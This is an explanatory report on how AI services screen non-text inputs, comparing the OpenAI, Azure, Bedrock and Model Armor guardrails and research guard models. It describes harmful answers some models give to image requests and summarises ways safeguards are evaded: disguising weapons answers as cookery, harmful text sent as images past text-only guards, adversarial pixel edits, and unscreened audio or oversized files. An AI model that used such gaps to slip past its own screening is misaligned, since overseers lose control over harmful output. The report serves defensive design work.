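# Whether to screen images, audio and documents sent to AI models: cost, latency and coverage

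## How non-text inputs are screened, and what providers cover now

Users of AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can attach photographs, voice recordings, video clips, spreadsheets and PDFs and ask questions about them. The companies that run these models, and the developers who build products on them, usually add screening, which is an automatic safety check on content going into or coming out of the model, separate from the model's own refusals. Many services check typed text far more thoroughly than anything else. A service uses text-only screening if it checks the typed words of a request but passes the attachment to the model unchecked.

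People who build and study these systems disagree about how much to screen. Some would screen only text, while others want to check every type of input before the model answers. A middle position, called a cascade, is to run a check that needs little computing on everything, and a more demanding one on whatever the first check flags. The disagreement is about how much computing the checks need, how long users wait for them, how much harm they stop, and how much coverage is enough. Coverage means the share of traffic, input types and harm categories that a check applies to.

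### From upload to answer

A user might upload a photo of handwritten notes to a chat service and type "Can you explain step three?" The question would be the same whether the notes were a bread recipe or instructions for a pipe bomb.

A service can check an uploaded photo before combining it with the user's question. The cheapest method is hash matching, which compares the file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, chiefly child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It finds only copies of pictures already on a list. An image classifier can also flag new pictures, because it scores the picture itself for content such as violence or nudity.

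Next the service assembles the full request: the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the typed question and the photo. A check on this combined request can pick up harm that neither the photo nor the text shows alone. A photo of a medicine bottle is harmless, and so is the question "How many of these would it take?", but together they may be a question about an overdose. Google Cloud's Model Armor, a screening service that developers can put in front of any model, does not accept prompts that combine text and images, according to the *Model Armor overview*. It also screens each prompt and each answer separately, without the earlier conversation. Developers who use it have to send the photo and the question separately, so no check covers the two together.

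The model then turns the request into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of computation. A small classifier called an activation probe can read those internal numbers instead of the raw photo. Only whoever runs the model can install a probe, because outside developers have no access to the model's internals.

Finally, a check can read the model's answer, either alone or together with the request that led to it. A check that reads both is called an exchange classifier. By this stage the model has put some of what it took from the photo into words, so even a text-only check can examine some of that content.

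Microsoft's overview of guardrails for Foundry, its Azure platform for running AI models, lists four places for a check: the user's input, the output and, for agents only, the call to a tool and the tool's response. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a file store. Checks on tool responses matter for attachments because a tool can return a PDF that no user uploaded. The guardrail that a developer gives an agent completely replaces the underlying model's guardrail. If the agent's guardrail has no violence control on tool responses, Azure doesn't scan them for violence, however strict the model's own settings are.

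### How a photo, a recording or a page becomes tokens

A language model works on tokens, the small units into which software splits its input. A text token is a short run of characters, about four by Google Cloud's count. For an image, a network called an image encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers before the language model runs. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, makes 32 rows of 32, or 1,024 squares, though many systems then merge neighbouring squares to reduce computation. The lists go into the same sequence as the words, and the model processes both in the same way.

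Audio is processed similarly, with an encoder splitting the recording into segments of a fraction of a second and turning each into numbers. Video usually becomes a series of still frames, with or without the soundtrack. Document processing varies the most, because a service may extract the text stored in the file, treat each page as an image, or do both. A scanned PDF often has no stored text.

A check on typed text takes a string of characters as input. In the example, that string contains only the five typed words, not the handwritten notes. The notes are converted directly from pixels to lists of numbers, so a stricter threshold on the text check would not help. To screen them, the service has to give the check another input.

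One way to screen an attachment is to turn it into text first. LiteLLM, a proxy that developers place between their product and a model, does this for voice. Its *Realtime API Guardrails* page says the proxy waits for a transcript of each spoken turn and checks it before the model may reply. Model Armor extracts and scans the text of PDFs and Office files. A transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds, and text extraction leaves out pictures; Model Armor does not screen images embedded in files. The language of the text can also affect how well it is screened. Azure's text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm have been specifically trained and tested in eight languages, which do not include Hindi, and Microsoft's page of default safety policies warns that quality may vary in others.

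### Guard models, and whether the answer waits

Many of these checks are guard models, which are trained to label content as safe or unsafe, often by category. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes one that is free to use and accepts text and images. For each of 13 categories, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not flag. Whether such a frame should be flagged depends on the service's own rules, and OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

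A blocking check must finish before the user sees an answer. An asynchronous check runs during or after the answer, so it can only stop the answer midway or trigger a later action, such as an account review. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, sells a screening service called Bedrock Guardrails for the models it hosts on Bedrock. Its *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for answers that a model streams piece by piece. The default mode holds back each chunk until it has been scanned, which slows the answer but improves accuracy. The other mode is asynchronous.

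OpenAI's built-in option returns moderation scores alongside a generated answer. For anyone who streams, this is effectively asynchronous, because the scores arrive only once the whole answer has been generated. Google Cloud lets developers choose between "inspect only", which logs a violation and lets the request through, and "inspect and block".

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the content filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the developer learns of it only from an error message in the results. To block unfiltered answers, an operator has to check for that message.

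### The arithmetic of rare harm

A hypothetical chat service handles one million requests a day. Of these, 80,000 carry an image, 20,000 carry a minute of audio and 10,000 carry a 20-page document (200,000 pages in total). If no request carries two attachments, 110,000 requests, or 11%, include content that a check on typed text can't read.

Recall is the share of harmful items that a check flags. A check that flags 90 out of 100 harmful photos has a recall of 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags. If it flags 10 out of 1,000 harmless photos, its false-positive rate is 1%. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful. If 80 of the example service's 80,000 daily photos are harmful, the base rate is 0.1%.

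The check would catch 72 of the 80 harmful photos, but it would also flag about 799 of the 79,920 harmless ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. If 10% of the photos were harmful, nine in ten of the same check's flags would be correct. A test set with a large share of harmful items will therefore make a check look much more precise than it is on ordinary traffic.

Developers can adjust the threshold to let less harmful content through, but the filter then blocks more harmless content. Google Cloud's Model Armor has three confidence levels, and Google advises against using the most sensitive one for general harm categories because it blocks too much harmless content.

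### What the main services document

The services differ in which inputs they accept and which harms they look for in each. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists audio and video as unsupported by the model behind its moderation endpoint. For Bedrock, AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* lists the image categories, and its *GuardrailContentBlock* reference shows that developers can submit only text or images to a guardrail. Model Armor's coverage depends on how a developer connects to it. According to Google Cloud's integration guide, direct calls can screen text, documents and images, while Model Armor built into other Google services screens only text, except in Gemini Enterprise, where it also screens documents.

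In the table, "not mentioned" means that the provider's pages on screening leave that input out. It does not mean that nothing checks it.

| Service | Text | Images | Audio | Video | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | Harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content (with a separate category for minors), violence | Self-harm, sexual content, violence | Not classified | Not supported | Not mentioned |
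| Microsoft, Azure guardrails | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, prompt attacks | The same, plus identifying people or inferring sensitive traits | Pages conflict | Not mentioned | Hidden instructions, where the developer marks off the document's text |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | The same six in four regions; the first four in eight preview regions | Not an accepted type | Not an accepted type | Not an accepted type |
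| Google Cloud, Model Armor by direct call | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit and dangerous content, CSAM, prompt attacks, sensitive data, malicious links | Policy violations, sensitive data, embedded threats | Not supported | Not supported | Safety, prompt attacks, sensitive data and malicious links, in extracted text |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor attached to Gemini models | As for direct calls | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |

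"Prompt attacks" are inputs that try to make a model ignore its rules. Developers configure or call all of the products in the table. Gemini's built-in filters and the classifiers that Anthropic runs on Claude are separate systems, and the table does not apply to them.

OpenAI's model checks images for six of its 13 categories. The other seven apply only to text and include hate, harassment, illicit advice and sexual content involving minors. A racist cartoon with no accompanying text therefore gets no check for hate. OpenAI says these categories return a score of 0 for an image, which a developer could mistake for a clean result, although its own sample output shows small non-zero scores instead. A separate field reliably shows whether a category was checked, because it lists the input types behind each score. For the war-film frame, the entry for hate is empty. One version of OpenAI's documentation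 tells developers never to send suspected CSAM to the general model, and points approved organisations to a dedicated image classifier.

AWS guardrails filter text by default, but developers have to switch image filtering on. AWS said at launch that image filtering for Bedrock was meant to fix a problem where a filter might catch harmful text but miss a picture of much the same thing. AWS's sample code turns on image filtering for hate, insults, sexual content and violence, but leaves misconduct and prompt attacks on text only, so anyone who copies it gets less coverage than the table suggests, even in the four fully supported regions. The image filter accepts PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB. It evaluates only the first 100 words of any writing in an image, so three-quarters of a photographed 400-word page would go unchecked. A newer Bedrock interface for running individual checks supports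 only text, according to AWS's *Concepts* page, though its message format leaves room for images and documents later.

Some of this coverage is recent. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Model Armor launched in February 2025, added support for Word, PowerPoint and Excel files in June 2025, and added image screening only in June 2026, as a preview. Each call can include one image of at most 4 MB, and since September 2025 the service has automatically skipped any file or text above that size. Many phone cameras produce photos larger than 4 MB, so an operator would need to shrink them first or decide how to handle unscreened ones.

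Request volume can also be a limit. Screening every prompt and answer in the example service with Model Armor would take two million calls a day, or about 1,390 a minute on average, and the photos would need additional calls. The default quota is 1,200 a minute, though customers can ask for more. Bedrock's fixed limit of 25 images a second is much less of a concern, because the service's photos arrive at about one a second on average, and rendering all 200,000 document pages as images would raise that to a little over three.

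"Screening" covers the widest range of things when applied to documents. According to Microsoft, Azure's document-specific check looks for instructions that a third party has hidden in a file to hijack the model, such as a command to leak data. It isn't meant to detect harmful content in a user's own PDF, such as a bomb-making manual. The ordinary text filters can catch the manual if the developer places its text in the prompt. If the model sees the pages only as images, the image filter has to catch it.

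### Does Azure filter audio?

In a 2025 version of its Azure page about audio models, Microsoft stated that the content filtering system does not run on prompts and completions that go through "audio models such as Whisper", which turns speech into text. The exclusion still stood in June 2026, when the guardrails overview covered every model that Azure sells directly, "except for prompts and completions processed by audio models such as Whisper."

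The page of default safety policies contradicts this, exempting only Whisper. It lists filters for audio models that cover hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers, along with a check for prompt attacks. The plain reading of the exclusion is that it also applies to models that hold spoken conversations, because the audio page that contains it covers GPT-4o's real-time voice model. The two pages could be reconciled if the exclusion applied only to transcription models. Neither page specifies whether any filter works on the sound or on a transcript.

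The difference hardly matters for a service that transcribes a recording with Whisper and hands the transcript to a chat model, because the transcript is then an ordinary prompt and the text filter applies to it. A service that shows the transcript straight to the user gets no filtering from Azure. It is unclear what happens when a user talks directly to an audio model, so a developer's best option is to test. Microsoft suggests sending a prompt that should trigger the filter and checking for an error. Its sample code sends typed text, though, so a developer who wants to test speech will have to make a recording.

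## The case for screening text only

Developers can give good reasons for screening only text. The harm from an attachment usually comes from the model's answer, such as working instructions for a weapon, and that answer is usually text. A check on the answer therefore works whether the user typed, photographed or spoke the request. The model's developer has also trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the check only has to catch the harmful answers the model still gives. Text guards are cheaper than guards for other inputs, and developers have used them for longer. Each additional check can also break, or turn away a user with an innocent question.

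The case for screening text only depends on screening the model's replies as well as the prompts. Most of it doesn't apply to a service that screens only typed prompts, because that service would miss a harmful request in a photo and wouldn't check the reply.

### Checking the answer instead of the upload

Some of the best evidence for screening only text comes from a guard that also accepts images. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model that Meta built to classify either a user's prompt, which combines an image and text, or the AI model's text answer. On Meta's internal test set, it caught 62.3% of harmful prompts and 91.6% of harmful answers, and wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless prompts and 1.6% of harmless answers. Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to ambiguous prompts. If a user sends a photo of several objects and asks "how do I buy this",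 whether the request is harmful depends on which object the user means. They recommend classifying the answer in such cases.

The guard was also harder to fool about answers than about prompts. In a worst-case test, the Meta team used full access to the guard to alter the images in 100 harmful conversations so that it would pass them as safe. Small changes to the pixels raised the share of harmful prompts that passed from 21% to 70%. The share of harmful answers that passed rose from 6% to 22%, and to only 27% with unlimited changes to the image. The guard seems to have judged answers mostly by their text, but it also had the image, so its 91.6% recall doesn't show how much a text-only guard would catch.

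Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, argue that screening answers serves users better than screening inputs. An input guard runs before the model responds, so it blocks a risky question even when the model would have replied with a warning. Li and Zhan tested this on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images and text, with questions that sound dangerous but aren't, each paired with a generated picture. Several published guards made refusals much more common. The objection applies to checks on typed prompts as well as to checks on photos, so a deployer who relies on it ought to loosen the prompt check too. Li and Zhan's own remedy uses the model's hidden states, rather than a text check, to predict whether the answer will be harmful. A developer who rents a model from someone else can't read those states.

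A check on answers also has to keep pace with the model as it writes. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a small guard that runs again after each sentence and stops the model at the first harmful one. Na reasons, much as the deployer does, that the evidence that an answer is harmful is usually in the answer. Checking a partial answer seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version of a text guard scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads finished text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a model called Safety Reasoner also classifies outputs as one layer of the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

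### Text-only guards from 2024 to 2026

Text-only screening was normal when developers first added image input to their products. Chi and colleagues (2024) described most existing guardrails for conversations with AI as text-only. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, called existing systems "almost exclusively text-based", with little or no support for images or audio. Both teams had an interest in stressing this gap, because each was introducing a guard that accepted more than text, and the second team works for a company that sells such guards.

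Developers still use text-only guards in 2026. *UniGuard* (2026) counts Qwen3Guard-Gen and Llama Guard 3 8B among widely used guardrails. According to *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate audio and video, Qwen3Guard-Gen and the newer YuFeng-XGuard-Reason read only text. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, describe Llama Guard 3 8B and another popular guard, WildGuard, as text-only. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) also describes the two guard models that OpenAI released for others to run as text-only. New text-only guards keep appearing. *SentGuard* (2026) presents one that checks answers sentence by sentence, and leaves audio, images and video to future work.

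Deployers can now use guards that take both text and images, and *Multi2AV-Safety* lists three recent ones: Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, SingGuard and Shieldstral. The lack of such tools was a fair excuse for screening only text in 2024, but it no longer is.

Screening only text is still cheaper and more accurate than screening images as well, though the gap has narrowed. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) introduces LeanGuard, a text guard with 395 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a user's device. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which also screens images, has 11 billion. But Na has released a guard with 500 million parameters that accepts images, so image support no longer requires a large model.

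Image guards still perform poorly on pictures sent without text. Na compares guards by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when a guard finds most harmful items and is usually right when it flags one. Na's main guard averaged 78 on typed prompts but scored 66 on a set of harmful images. The best guard compared scored 71 on those images. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.48 out of 100, although Meta had warned that it wasn't meant to classify images by themselves.

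### How an extra check can do damage

Adding images to a text check can make it miss more attacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested guards on simulated household robots, using instructions written to get the robot to do something dangerous. When Llama Guard 3 Vision checked the robot's plan from text alone, it let through 44% of the attacks. When it also had the robot's camera image, it let through 66%. With the image, it wrongly blocked 12% of harmless instructions, down from 22%. Wang and colleagues suspect that an ordinary domestic scene made the request look safer.

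All of those attacks were in the text, so the result doesn't apply to harmful images, but it is a good reason not to feed everything into one guard. An operator can avoid the problem by leaving the text check unchanged and running a separate check on the image.

Avinash and colleagues warn that chaining several separate checks slows an application down and makes it less reliable. Zhang and colleagues found that an image-reading guard can close the gap left by text guards, but note that wider coverage also leads to more refusals of harmless requests.

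### Does the model refuse anyway?

Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests as typed text, then sent the same words as images. Each guard screened the requests before they reached the model. WildGuard blocked all 100 typed requests and Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 81, but these two text guards blocked none of the requests sent as images. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 in each format. The two text guards also passed every harmless image request, because they had received nothing to judge.

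How much this mattered depended on the model behind the guard. Without a guard, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 3% of the typed requests and 6% of the image requests, so a deployer using it could reasonably argue that the model's own refusals filled the gap. Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests without a guard, 59% and 61% with the two text guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

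For a service that screens only typed prompts and runs a model like Pixtral, that result nearly refutes the case for screening text only. It doesn't settle the question for a service that also checks answers, because Zhang and colleagues tested only input guards. A text check on the answers might have caught many of Pixtral's harmful ones.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, give deployers a reason to trust the answer check more than the model's refusals. They hid secrets in a model's standing instructions, then had an automated attacker try to extract them past nine defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Fixed rules that searched the answers for the secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for verifying such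 defences. The task also suits fixed rules unusually well, because the operator knows exactly which secret to look for, whereas dangerous advice can take any wording.

### When the answer looks harmless by itself

Some answers give no sign of what they are about. Anthropic had this problem with the classifiers that stop people from using Claude to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, and the answer classifier did not have access to the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this separation by getting the model to use innocent-sounding substitutes, such as calling chemical reagents food flavourings, so that the answer alone could be mistaken for cookery.

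Anthropic's replacement was an exchange classifier that keeps checking while the model writes. To compare the two systems, Anthropic offered bounties for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. The attackers had eight test questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of them, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer.

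The older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in about 226,000. The exchange classifier's rate per query was 53% lower, but it used about 50% more computing. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes it as having "cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half". Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

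These numbers are small. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The improvement is probably real, because two later Anthropic systems that also read both sides had few vulnerabilities. One had five in 569,000 queries and the other had one in 198,000.

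A text-only exchange classifier can lose this advantage when a request includes a photo. In the example of the photographed medicine bottle, it would receive only a vague question and a number in reply, because the medicine's name is in the photo. Chi and colleagues describe a similar privacy problem. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to flag answers that identify a real person from a picture, including answers to questions like "What makes her famous?" Without the picture, such an answer could pass for an ordinary biography, so a text classifier would have about as little context as Anthropic's old answer classifier.

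Cunningham and colleagues report no tests with images, audio or documents, and Anthropic's summary doesn't mention them either. Anthropic may still screen such inputs, but without test results nobody can assume the 53% fall would carry over to conversations with attachments.

Defenders of text-only screening can argue that an answer detailed enough to help someone do harm will usually name its materials and steps, which a text check can look for. Disguising an answer also makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on very hard science questions under two attacks that scrambled the request and the answer, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The argument is also weaker for photos, because the user with the medicine bottle hasn't disguised anything, and the model can answer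 as well as usual.

Another reply is that the service could caption each picture and run the text check on the caption. Li and Zhan mention an earlier system that adds captions to a text guard. The caption might well include the name on the bottle, but a deployer who does this has started screening images.

### Which products it suits

Text-only screening suits products whose answers are too limited to do much harm. An expense tool might read thousands of photographed receipts a day and return only a date, a shop and a total. Its operator knows what a valid answer looks like and can reject anything else with a fixed rule. Text-only screening also suits a writing assistant whose users rarely attach anything, as long as the model behind it refuses harmful requests in pictures about as reliably as typed ones. The operator can test that by sending the same requests as text and as pictures with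 the guard switched off. Zhang and colleagues also recommend counting the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals, which costs nothing extra and would soon show if the guard never blocks requests with attachments.

Text-only screening is a poor fit for a general assistant that lets users upload anything and ask anything about it, such as the hypothetical chat service, where 11% of requests carry an attachment. It is also a poor fit for voice products unless someone transcribes the model's speech for the check. Developers on Azure can't simply rely on Microsoft's filter instead, because Microsoft's pages conflict on whether it covers audio. An agent can do harm through a tool, for example by sending a file to a stranger, before it has written any answer to check. Checking the answer also does nothing about an uploaded file that is itself illegal, such as CSAM.

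## The case for screening every type of input before the model answers

A general assistant accepts almost any upload, and its operator can't predict what users will ask about each one. Advocates of full screening want such a service to check every photo, recording, video and document, along with the typed question, before the model answers.

Supporters of screening every input type argue that a harmful request keeps its meaning when a user photographs it or reads it aloud instead of typing it. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two text guards blocked most typed requests but none of the same words sent as pictures. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally in *OMNIGUARD* that unsafe input can arrive as text, image, video, audio or any mixture, so a guard for only one or two of these leaves the rest open. Their paper introduces a guard for all four.

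Screening has to come before the model answers because checking the answer is too late for illegal uploads and for agents that act before they reply. According to the model card for Meta's Llama Guard 4, filtering inputs reduced safety violations more than filtering answers did in some internal tests. It also increased refusals more, which Li and Zhan object to.

An input type that isn't screened may also attract misuse once people know about it. Providers publish which inputs their filters accept, and attaching a photo takes no skill. Measurements of how many people switch to unscreened inputs are hard to find, so this part of the argument rests on common sense.

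Suppose people do switch, and the harmful share of the example service's 80,000 daily photos rises from 0.1% to 1%. A check with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would catch 720 of the 800 harmful photos and wrongly flag 792 harmless ones. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in twelve before. The operator might never see such a high share of correct flags, because the people the check would have caught may go elsewhere once it is running. A low number of correct flags after launch is therefore weak evidence that the check was unnecessary.

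### Harmless apart, harmful together

Some harm, like the overdose question about the photographed medicine bottle, exists only in the combination of a picture and a sentence. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ShieldVLM*, call this multimodal implicit toxicity, where each part "appears benign on its own but conveys hazard when combined". One of their milder examples pairs a sentence about telling jokes with a picture of people in mourning. Each would pass a separate check because it is harmless alone, but telling jokes to the mourners is offensive.

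The harm in that example comes from context. The researchers name four other ways harm can arise: the picture changes what a word refers to, a symbol stands for something hostile, the picture and words together imply an intention, or the harm is apparent only to someone with certain cultural or factual knowledge. Most of the models they tested were best at spotting harm that came from context and had trouble when it depended on symbols or background knowledge.

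To test guards, the researchers assembled 2,100 such pairs of text and images. They took 626 from existing collections and made most of the rest by having one model write a harmless-looking sentence and a picture description, and another draw the picture. People then checked each pair. On a test set that was half harmful, OpenAI's moderation endpoint classified about 50% correctly, because it passed nearly everything. Llama Guard 3 Vision was right on 52% of the pairs sent as prompts, compared with 73% of prompts with more obvious harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model instructed to reason about each pair, was right on 89%, so the harm is detectable. The researchers consider large general models too expensive for screening at scale.

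The result overstates the danger somewhat. "Toxicity" here includes misinformation and breaches of morality, which OpenAI's endpoint has no categories for, so some of the endpoint's failures reflect differences in policy. In one worked example, the question and its picture together imply that penguins can fly. The collection also has exactly 300 pairs in each of its seven risk categories, so it can't show how often such requests reach a real service.

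Two models were less accurate at judging exchanges that included an answer than at judging requests, which counts against relying on the answer check. GPT-4o judged 87.5% of the requests correctly, but only 57% of a set of 254 exchanges that included the model's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 89% to 66%. Cui and colleagues think that judging an exchange is harder because the guard has to connect the question, the picture and the answer. Both models had the picture, which a text check on the answer would lack.

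### Putting the picture and the words in one sequence

A guard can catch harm that comes from combining an image with text only if it processes them together, as Llama Guard 4 does. The service sends it the user's prompt, or the prompt and the answer, with any images attached. The images and words form one sequence from the first layer, so every layer can relate a word to part of a picture. The guard then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for whichever of its 14 categories it predicts the content violates. One of the categories applies only to text.

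Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Each layer of Scout has one sub-network, or expert, that processes every token, and sixteen others that process only the tokens a router sends them. Meta removed the sixteen and the routers, which left a model with 12 billion parameters. It then trained that model on data from its two previous guards, one for text and one for images, plus some new examples. About three quarters of the data was text only, and the rest included images.

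That mixture favours text. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues' *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports that Llama Guard 4 did poorly on datasets made up mainly of images and attributes this to its focus on conversations. According to the card, limits in Llama Guard 4's training data may also affect judgments that need common sense, which combined harm often calls for.

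Long documents are another weak point. Meta tested the guard mostly on prompts with a few images, usually three. A 20-page document rendered as 20 images is well outside that range. A service could send the pages one at a time, but the guard would then miss any harm that depends on two pages together.

### Writing out the reasons

Some newer guards produce an explanation as well as a label. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one for text, images, video and audio, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The guard writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict on the request and another on the answer. A service that screens requests before the model answers can use only the verdict on the request.

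The researchers trained it in two stages. A larger model, which had the correct labels, wrote reasoning for 181,000 examples, and the guard learned to imitate it. The second stage used only examples that the guard sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each output earned half a point for each correct verdict. If both were correct, the guard lost points for exceeding a target length, according to this formula:

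penalty = β × tanh((length − target) / target)

Here β is the largest possible penalty, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. A correct output gets no penalty at or below the target length, and 76% of β at twice that length. Wrong outputs get no length penalty, so training doesn't push the guard to cut its reasoning short on cases it hasn't solved.

The training data include VLSBench, which supplied 430 of the pairs in Cui and colleagues' set, so the guard was trained on examples of combined harm. The researchers also want it to follow events in order. Many guards treat a video as a set of still frames, so they can miss a tutorial in which every frame looks harmless and only the sequence of steps is dangerous.

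OmniGuard, a guard by Zhu, Wen and colleagues, accepts the same four types of input and comes in the same two sizes. The paper lists its outputs as a verdict, then the violated categories, then an explanation. If the guard writes them in that order, the explanation comes too late to shape the verdict. But the paper also calls the explanation an intermediate step, so the actual order isn't entirely clear. The only combination of input types the paper lists in the training data is text with images, although the researchers also test the guard on text with video and text with audio.

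Cui and colleagues got some idea of what reasoning adds by retraining their own guard to give only a label. Its accuracy on combined harm barely changed, from 85.0% to 84.2%, but on more obvious harm from unfamiliar sources it fell from 89.2% to 83.7%. They suspect that the label-only version had learned superficial patterns in their data. That seems likely, since most of the harmful pictures came from an image generator, while the safe statements in the training set came from ordinary captioned photographs.

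Avinash and colleagues compared similar versions of Protect, a guard from the company FutureAGI that accepts text, images and audio. Protect was worse at finding violations in all four of its categories when it reasoned before giving a label, and they describe it as sometimes overthinking. The two results are compatible because this test used data much like the training data, and reasoning seems to help most with content that differs from what the guard was trained on. New kinds of misuse differ in this way, which is a fair argument for accepting the extra computation that reasoning requires.

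An operator can also get the explanation without delaying the request. Protect gives its label first, and the service blocks or passes the request as soon as the label arrives. The explanation follows and goes into a log for auditors. SafeVision, an image guard (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025), lets the operator choose in the prompt between a label alone and a label with an explanation. The fast mode could run on every picture and the slower one on cases that a person will review. SafeVision checks only pictures, so neither mode can detect harm that depends on the user's question.

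### Covering every type without covering combinations

Protect has the same gap for a different reason. It is a single base model with four adapters (small sets of added weights), one each for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt attacks. Its developers kept memes and screenshots containing text in the training data but left out any image that came with a separate caption, so the guard was never trained on a photo paired with a typed question. It also had no training examples of prompt attacks in images, because public ones are scarce.

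Its audio training has a similar weakness. Avinash and colleagues want a guard that processes sound directly because a transcript loses the speaker's tone. To get enough recordings, they had a speech synthesiser read their text examples in various accents and moods, and gave each recording the label of its text. A sentence kept the same label whether the voice was happy or angry, so the guard had little chance to learn when tone matters.

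### One word in reply to the operator's question

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, has 3 billion parameters and accepts text, images or both. It screens content using a question that the operator writes instead of a fixed list of categories. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains this choice by noting that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

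Each request has three parts. The first sets the context and how strict to be, the second is a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the third is the content. The guard produces a single token. The software ignores every possible token except "yes" and "no", takes the raw scores the guard gives those two, z_yes and z_no, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

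s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the two raw scores are equal, s is 0.5, which is the default threshold for flagging. If "yes" leads by 2, s is about 0.88.

To make the guard's answers depend closely on the question, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a similar one. A rewritten text might describe a kidnapping without physical violence. Mistral trained the guard on that text twice, with "yes" as the right answer to the question about kidnapping and "no" to the one about violence. Photos are harder to rewrite, so for images Mistral mostly varied the questions. Images make up about one in twelve of the 54.1 million training examples.

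The design is weak at detecting combined harm. Calvi and colleagues label a training example with an image and text as unsafe only if at least one part is unsafe on its own. By that rule, the mourners and the jokes would count as safe. An operator could write a question about the picture and text together, but the guard has had little training on cases where only the combination is harmful.

The number of calls also adds to the cost. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* model card advises asking one question per policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the rules of the social network Bluesky by making ten calls for each post, one for each type of harm. At ten calls per photo, the example service would need 800,000 calls a day. Asking one broad question that lists all the categories takes a single call, but it gives only one score and doesn't show which rule the content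 broke.

Llama Guard 4's built-in categories can be changed. The same study replaced them with Bluesky's rules through the software that ran the model. SafeVision also lets operators add a category by describing it in the prompt.

### Research releases and products

| Guard | Inputs | What it returns | Main trade-off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Text, images | Safe or unsafe, with categories | Training data mostly text | Open to commercial use |
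| OmniGuard | Text, images, video, audio | Verdict, categories, explanation | Trained on few kinds of combination | Research release |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | Text, images, video, audio | Reasoning, then verdicts | Long output before the verdict | Research release |
| Shieldstral | Text, images | Score from 0 to 1 | One question per call, no explanation | Public preview, open to commercial use |
| SafeVision | Images | Label, with or without explanation | Ignores the user's question | Research release |
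| Protect | Text, images, audio | Pass or fail, then explanation | No training on image and text pairs | Company describes production use |

Only Protect comes with a description of how it runs in production, written by its own developer, FutureAGI, which has published only the text version of the model. Developers clearly use Llama Guard 4, since Meta's *llama-guard-4-12b* page on Replicate, a model-hosting service, shows 76,900 runs, but that count doesn't identify the products behind them. Shieldstral is in public preview, according to Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) documentation, and Mistral says it is still working on longer documents and broader multimodal safety.

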